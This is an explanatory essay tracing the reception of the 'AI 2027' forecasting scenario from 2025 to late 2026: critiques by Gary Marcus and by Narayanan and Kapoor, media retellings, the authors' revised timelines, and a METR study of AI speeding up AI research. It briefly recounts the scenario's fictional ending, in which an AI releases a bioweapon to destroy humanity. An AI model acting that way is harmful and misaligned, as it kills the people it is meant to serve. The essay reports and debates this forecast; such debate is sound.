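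The survey is less damaging to AI 2027 than it looks, because Kokotajlo had already agreed on Hard Fork that AGI would need new approaches, and in the story the AIs find them. The disagreement is over how long an idea takes to develop once AIs do most of the work, and the survey result does not bear on that. The Times also argued that machines typically repeat or enhance what they have seen before. A Slashdot commenter countered with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that had found faster ways of doing some matrix calculations.

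Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, wrote the harshest of the May reviews, soon after Vance's interview. He agreed with the authors that the world was unprepared for superhuman AI, and he could not rule out AGI within ten years. But in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he called their scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He thought the storytelling made it persuasive, and thanked the novelist Ewan Morrison for helping him spot the techniques. For example, when the authors needed to explain how Agent-3 worked, they moved to a scene where the president is briefed on it.

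Marcus thought AI 2027 ignored AI's long history of missed deadlines. He cited predictions from 2012 that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017, and from 2023 that hallucinations would be gone within months. In AI 2027, agents stumble over errands in mid-2025, and by the end of the year an AI is "great" at helping with AI research. Marcus seriously doubted that this could happen in six months, and noted that any delay would push back everything after it.

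Marcus then tried to estimate the probability of the whole scenario by supposing that it depended on eight independent developments, each with a 5 percent chance of happening on time. The chance of all eight happening on time would be 0.05 to the eighth power, or about one in 26 billion. He concluded that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

That result depends almost entirely on the 5 percent figure, which Marcus called generous but did not derive from anything. At 50 percent each, the chance of all eight is about 0.4 percent, and at 80 percent it is about 17 percent. The developments are also far from independent, since each AI in the story helps to build the next. And the calculation counts a late step as a failed one, although the scenario's warning may still be right if the superhuman coder arrives in 2029 and the story as written is wrong. In its April replies to critics,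 the AI Futures Project had already accepted that shocks would more likely than not delay the smooth path it described. Both sides therefore thought that events would probably not follow the scenario as written, but Marcus expected the delay to last years if not decades.

Marcus's objection to how the AI improves is harder to answer. In the story, Agent-2 improves every day by learning from data that other copies of it produce. Marcus pointed out that this works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. Nobody knows how to produce reliable training data about a drone war between India and Pakistan or the effects of a 30 percent tariff. The objection is weaker against the scenario's early steps, which depend mainly on coding, than against its later claim that AI becomes better than people at everything, including politics and military strategy.

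Marcus praised the research supplement on timelines but argued that it undercut the story. The supplement compares several forecasts of when a superhuman coder will arrive, and by his reading only one gave even a 50 percent chance of that happening by 2027. He complained that the main text didn't make this clear. That criticism is fair, because the website explained the difference between its most likely year and its median only in a footnote.

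He also thought AI 2027 would speed up the race it warned about. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise money by persuading investors that AGI is close, and outsiders were now making the same case for free. A plot about conflict between the United States and China would also encourage hawks in both countries to spend more. Saffron Huang had raised a similar worry in April. Like her, Marcus described a plausible effect, but he named no investor or official whom AI 2027 had influenced this way. He preferred an idea he had proposed in 2017, an international research project on AI safety modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN.

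### AI as normal technology

Late in May, Joshua Rothman presented a fuller sceptical theory in the New Yorker. His essay *Two Paths for A.I.* contrasted AI 2027 with *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the same spring by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society as profoundly as electricity did, but over decades, and they think people can control it by familiar means.

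Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI progress slowing down. Their follow-up later in 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, described four stages between an invention and its effects. Developers improve what a model can do, companies turn it into useful products, people learn to use them, and organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a more capable model does not remove the limits on the later stages. American air traffic controllers still use technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the problems caused by not modernizing are obvious. Rothman's essay gave the example of Moderna's Covid vaccine, which the company designed within days in January 2020 but took most of the year to test and bring to the public.

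Kokotajlo could accept much of this and still expect an intelligence explosion, because in AI 2027 the crucial work happens inside one company before most people have used the new systems. The AI Futures Project had made this argument in April in reply to the writer Anton Leicht, who argued that investors would stop paying for ever larger models unless AI first succeeded in the wider economy. The project expected the explosion to take only about a year, and thought private demonstrations would persuade investors to keep funding the work for that long. It noted that Safe Superintelligence, which had never released a product, was valued at $30 billion.

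Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI systems cannot overcome the outside limits on building and deploying them just by improving their own design. This is why they said little about self-improving AI, which surprised Alexander, who considers it a central point of disagreement. They also distinguish between what an AI can do and the power that people give it. They argue that developers can control an AI with the wrong goals, and that doing so does not seem especially hard. In AI 2027, by contrast, governments willingly hand over power because they fear losing to each other. Vance's uncertainty about a pause is slight evidence for Kokotajlo's view, since such limits hold only if politicians are willing to enforce them.

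The two forecasts are difficult to score against each other. When AI 2027's supporters asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that it would look much as it did in 2025. But they declined to write a scenario for 2035 or 2045, because they think later outcomes depend on choices people have yet to make. They also warned readers not to take a disappointing model as support for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it, which means most news about AI can't be used to test the theory. They did make two testable predictions, that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had missed their premise,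 which is that human intelligence is special because people master tools, including AI, and not because of biology.

Rothman complained that experts who disagree this deeply make it easy for politicians to do nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the two camps could support some of the same policies without agreeing on a forecast, and they were already working with AI 2027's authors on a joint statement of what both sides agreed on.

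## June 2025 to December 2026: the BBC film, online video and revised dates

The BBC first covered AI 2027 four months after its release. BBC World Service's *AI2027* (2025), an eight-minute film, appeared on YouTube on 1 August. BBC News' *AI and the Future of Humanity* (2025), a 24-minute television episode by the reporter Joe Tidy, followed a day later.

The BBC World Service illustrated its film with AI video tools, including Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora. The film opens in a utopia where people barely have to work, and the narrator then says a group of AI researchers predict that humanity will end within five years of that utopia. Most of the film retells the scenario's race ending. The narrator never gives the authors' odds or mentions that their median dates were later than 2027.

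The film also gets the date of the extinction wrong. In AI 2027 the AI releases its bioweapon in 2030, but the narrator says this happens in the mid-2030s and a chapter heading on YouTube gives 2035. Someone may have misread "mid-2030". The later date makes the forecast sound slower than it was, the opposite of the impression Roose had given.

Gary Marcus speaks for the critics in a segment of just over a minute, starting five and a half minutes in. He calls the scenario "not impossible, but extremely unlikely to happen soon" and praises its vividness for making people think. In his May review he treated the same vividness as a trick. The narrator also complains that the paper does not explain how the AIs improve so much. This is unfair, because the takeoff supplement estimates every step, even if its numbers are shaky. Thomas Larsen then describes the slowdown ending and warns that it leaves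 a tiny group with enormous power. Viewers heard no probabilities, but they did hear an author, a critic and both endings, which is more than Roose's readers got in April.

The BBC's *Na so AI fit take destroy human beings for 2027?*, a written version in Pidgin for West African readers, cited Yundan Gong, an expert on China at King's College London. Gong said that Chinese discussion of AI 2027 had mostly stayed on informal forums and personal blogs, where people treated it as semi-science fiction. That fits the small audiences for most of the Chinese items in April. The BBC also said that the heads of the big AI companies seemed to be ignoring the paper.

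Other outlets dropped some of the BBC's caution when they passed the film on. In India, The Free Press Journal's *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?* gave 2037 as the year by which AI would destroy humanity and offered readers "chilling footage" of how it would happen.

### Ten million views

The most popular retelling was *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a half-hour film presented by Aric Floyd and released by the careers charity 80,000 Hours in July 2025. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) announced the film to the charity's 500,000 newsletter subscribers and argued that it was time for the broader public to join the conversation. The producers had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The film had 8.9 million by December 2025, and Messinger and Floyd (2026) reported in *New Video* on 10 March that it had recently passed 10 million. It cost about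 $160,000 including staff time, or less than two cents per view.

Good production helped attract viewers, and so did the subject. A video about AI 2027 by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan drew about eight times her usual audience, and the BBC film did unusually well for its channel. The charity's next film had the same presenter and cost slightly more than the previous one. It was about Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, calling itself "MechaHitler", and had 2.7 million views by December 2025, though it had been online for about three months less.

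By then people had spent 1.4 million hours watching the AI 2027 film, an average of about nine and a half minutes per view, or 29 percent of its length. Some people who follow AI forecasting complained that the film didn't tell viewers how much the forecast depended on the authors' own guesses, or that critics such as Peter Johnson had disputed the timelines model.

### The press after GPT-5

While the videos were spreading, newspapers and magazines were becoming more sceptical. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after a long build-up, and reviewers were disappointed. In *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (The New Yorker, 12 August 2025), Cal Newport treated the release as the latest sign that progress on language models had stalled. Newport was standing in for Joshua Rothman, who had compared AI 2027 with the "normal technology" view in May. Rothman had not chosen between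 them, but Newport wrote that critics like Marcus now seemed "increasingly moderate".

Eight days later, a New York Times newsletter took a similar view. In *We're already living in the post-A.I. future*, Wallace-Wells (2025) suggested that the year's breakout text on AI might be Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, and did not mention AI 2027. He wrote that calling AI "normal" would have been contrarian a year earlier but was now closer to conventional wisdom. He pointed out that Sam Altman had told CNBC that AGI was not "a superuseful term", and that Eric Schmidt, a longtime AI booster, wanted Silicon Valley to stop obsessing over it.

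Neither a disappointing product nor a change in how executives talk is strong evidence about how fast AI will improve over several years. Wallace-Wells seemed to recognize this and ended by warning that the past year should not make anyone confident about what was coming. His column has held up better than Newport's as a result.

On 12 November 2025, Asterisk Magazine published the joint statement that Narayanan and Kapoor had been preparing with the AI Futures Project.

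### Later dates, badly reported

The authors were also moving their AGI forecasts later. The AI Futures Project published a history of the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland each saw a 50 percent chance of AGI.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

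Lifland moved his date in July because the team had corrected its timelines model and because of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He moved it again in November after seeing early results from a replacement model. Kokotajlo wrote that month that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. He had made changes this large before, as his 2018 forecasts had implied a median of about 2070.

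The team released the new model on 31 December 2025, and several newspapers reported it as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a typical example, said that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and that 2034 was the new horizon for superintelligence.

This compared two different kinds of estimate, since 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year, while the model produced the new dates from median estimates of its inputs. The displayed inputs were also Lifland's, though the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror implied that the result was Kokotajlo's view. Comparing superintelligence in late 2027 with superintelligence in 2034 suggests a delay of more than six years, but Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by less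 than three years.

The AI Futures Project complained about these errors but accepted part of the blame, since it had not presented its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It changed the model's website to show Kokotajlo's estimates first. Readers who had seen only the 2025 headlines would naturally have thought the group had been sure of 2027 and had now been proved wrong.

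### The authors mark their own work

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It found that the quantities the team could measure had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on track.

AI 2027 predicted that AI would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion predicted. Much as the scenario described, AI agents had arrived but had struggled to win wide use. The leading American companies were at most two months apart, whereas the scenario's fictional company, OpenBrain, led its rivals by three to nine months. Max Harms had predicted in April 2025 that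 the race would be this close.

The 65 percent figure depends on how the team averaged. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but nearly half of the predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged by category instead. A bigger problem is that the team estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research, the measure most central to the scenario, had grown only 17 percent as much as predicted. Benchmark scores and new data centres could be nearly on schedule without bringing an intelligence explosion any closer.

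In April 2026, the team moved its dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August, it put the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That update described the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", as very accurate. The chapter on the middle of the year was less accurate. China had not merged its AI projects, and the team did not think OpenAI or Anthropic was as secure as OpenBrain was in the story.

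### November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published the first detailed outside study of AI speeding up AI research, the process on which the AI 2027 scenario depends. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks looking at whether this was happening at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance probably accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

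The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

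Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reversed course in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (Eighty percent of a doubling, on a multiplicative scale, is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7.) That put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

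Lifland and colleagues' simplest argument assumes that progress continues in a straight line at its recent pace, with no runaway loop. On that assumption, they found that the superhuman researcher probably arrives by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. But in August, even the team's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. Such a surprising result is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model, especially when so much of the evidence is secret.

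Other forecasters also changed their views. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that Dwarkesh Patel, who had been sceptical when he interviewed the AI 2027 authors on launch day, now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found that many sceptics remained.

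The press changed its tone again. AP (2026) reported METR's finding on the day it came out, and local American television stations carried the story on their websites. Two weeks later, Croxton (2026) wrote in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, on the military news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year.

Newport's suggestion that AI might not get much better has proved the least accurate of the 2025 judgements. Marcus was right that AI would not be great at AI research as a whole by the end of 2025, but his expectation of a delay lasting years or decades now looks wrong. Lifland's median of 2035, which he held as recently as January 2026, also looks wrong. Superhuman coders do not yet exist, but METR's central estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is already within the range that the Inference Magazine reviewer expected from them.

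METR's findings weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's theory less, because the theory is mainly about how slowly the rest of society adopts AI, and METR studied a single laboratory. AI 2027 has not been confirmed either, because it does not predict a superhuman coder until March 2027.

The AI Futures Project published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026 and called it "the least bad plan we currently know of". Critics of AI 2027 had worried that officials would read it as a reason to race, whereas *Plan A* describes how the United States and China could agree to slow AI development. Kokotajlo stressed that it was a proposal and not a prediction in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast (summarized in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, and in November his team called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international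 agreement.

### Views and beliefs

The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. AI 2027 forecast that 20 percent would name AI in October 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* listed public concern about AI as the scenario's biggest error so far, because Gallup's survey had shown no increase by August 2026.

The team suspected it had picked a poor measure, because AI seemed to its members a much bigger topic than a year earlier. A commenter replied that the team mostly meets people who care about AI and should trust the survey over its own impressions. One author agreed that an outsider with no other information should trust the survey, but suggested looking at other signs, such as how many members of Congress talk about catastrophic risks from AI.

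Gallup's question is a useful check on the video figures, although it does not count people who worry about AI but name prices or immigration instead. Ten million views could represent at most about 4 percent of American adults, and the true share is lower because many views came from people abroad or from repeat viewers. 80,000 Hours knows how long people watched, but it has no good data on who they were or whether the film changed what they did.
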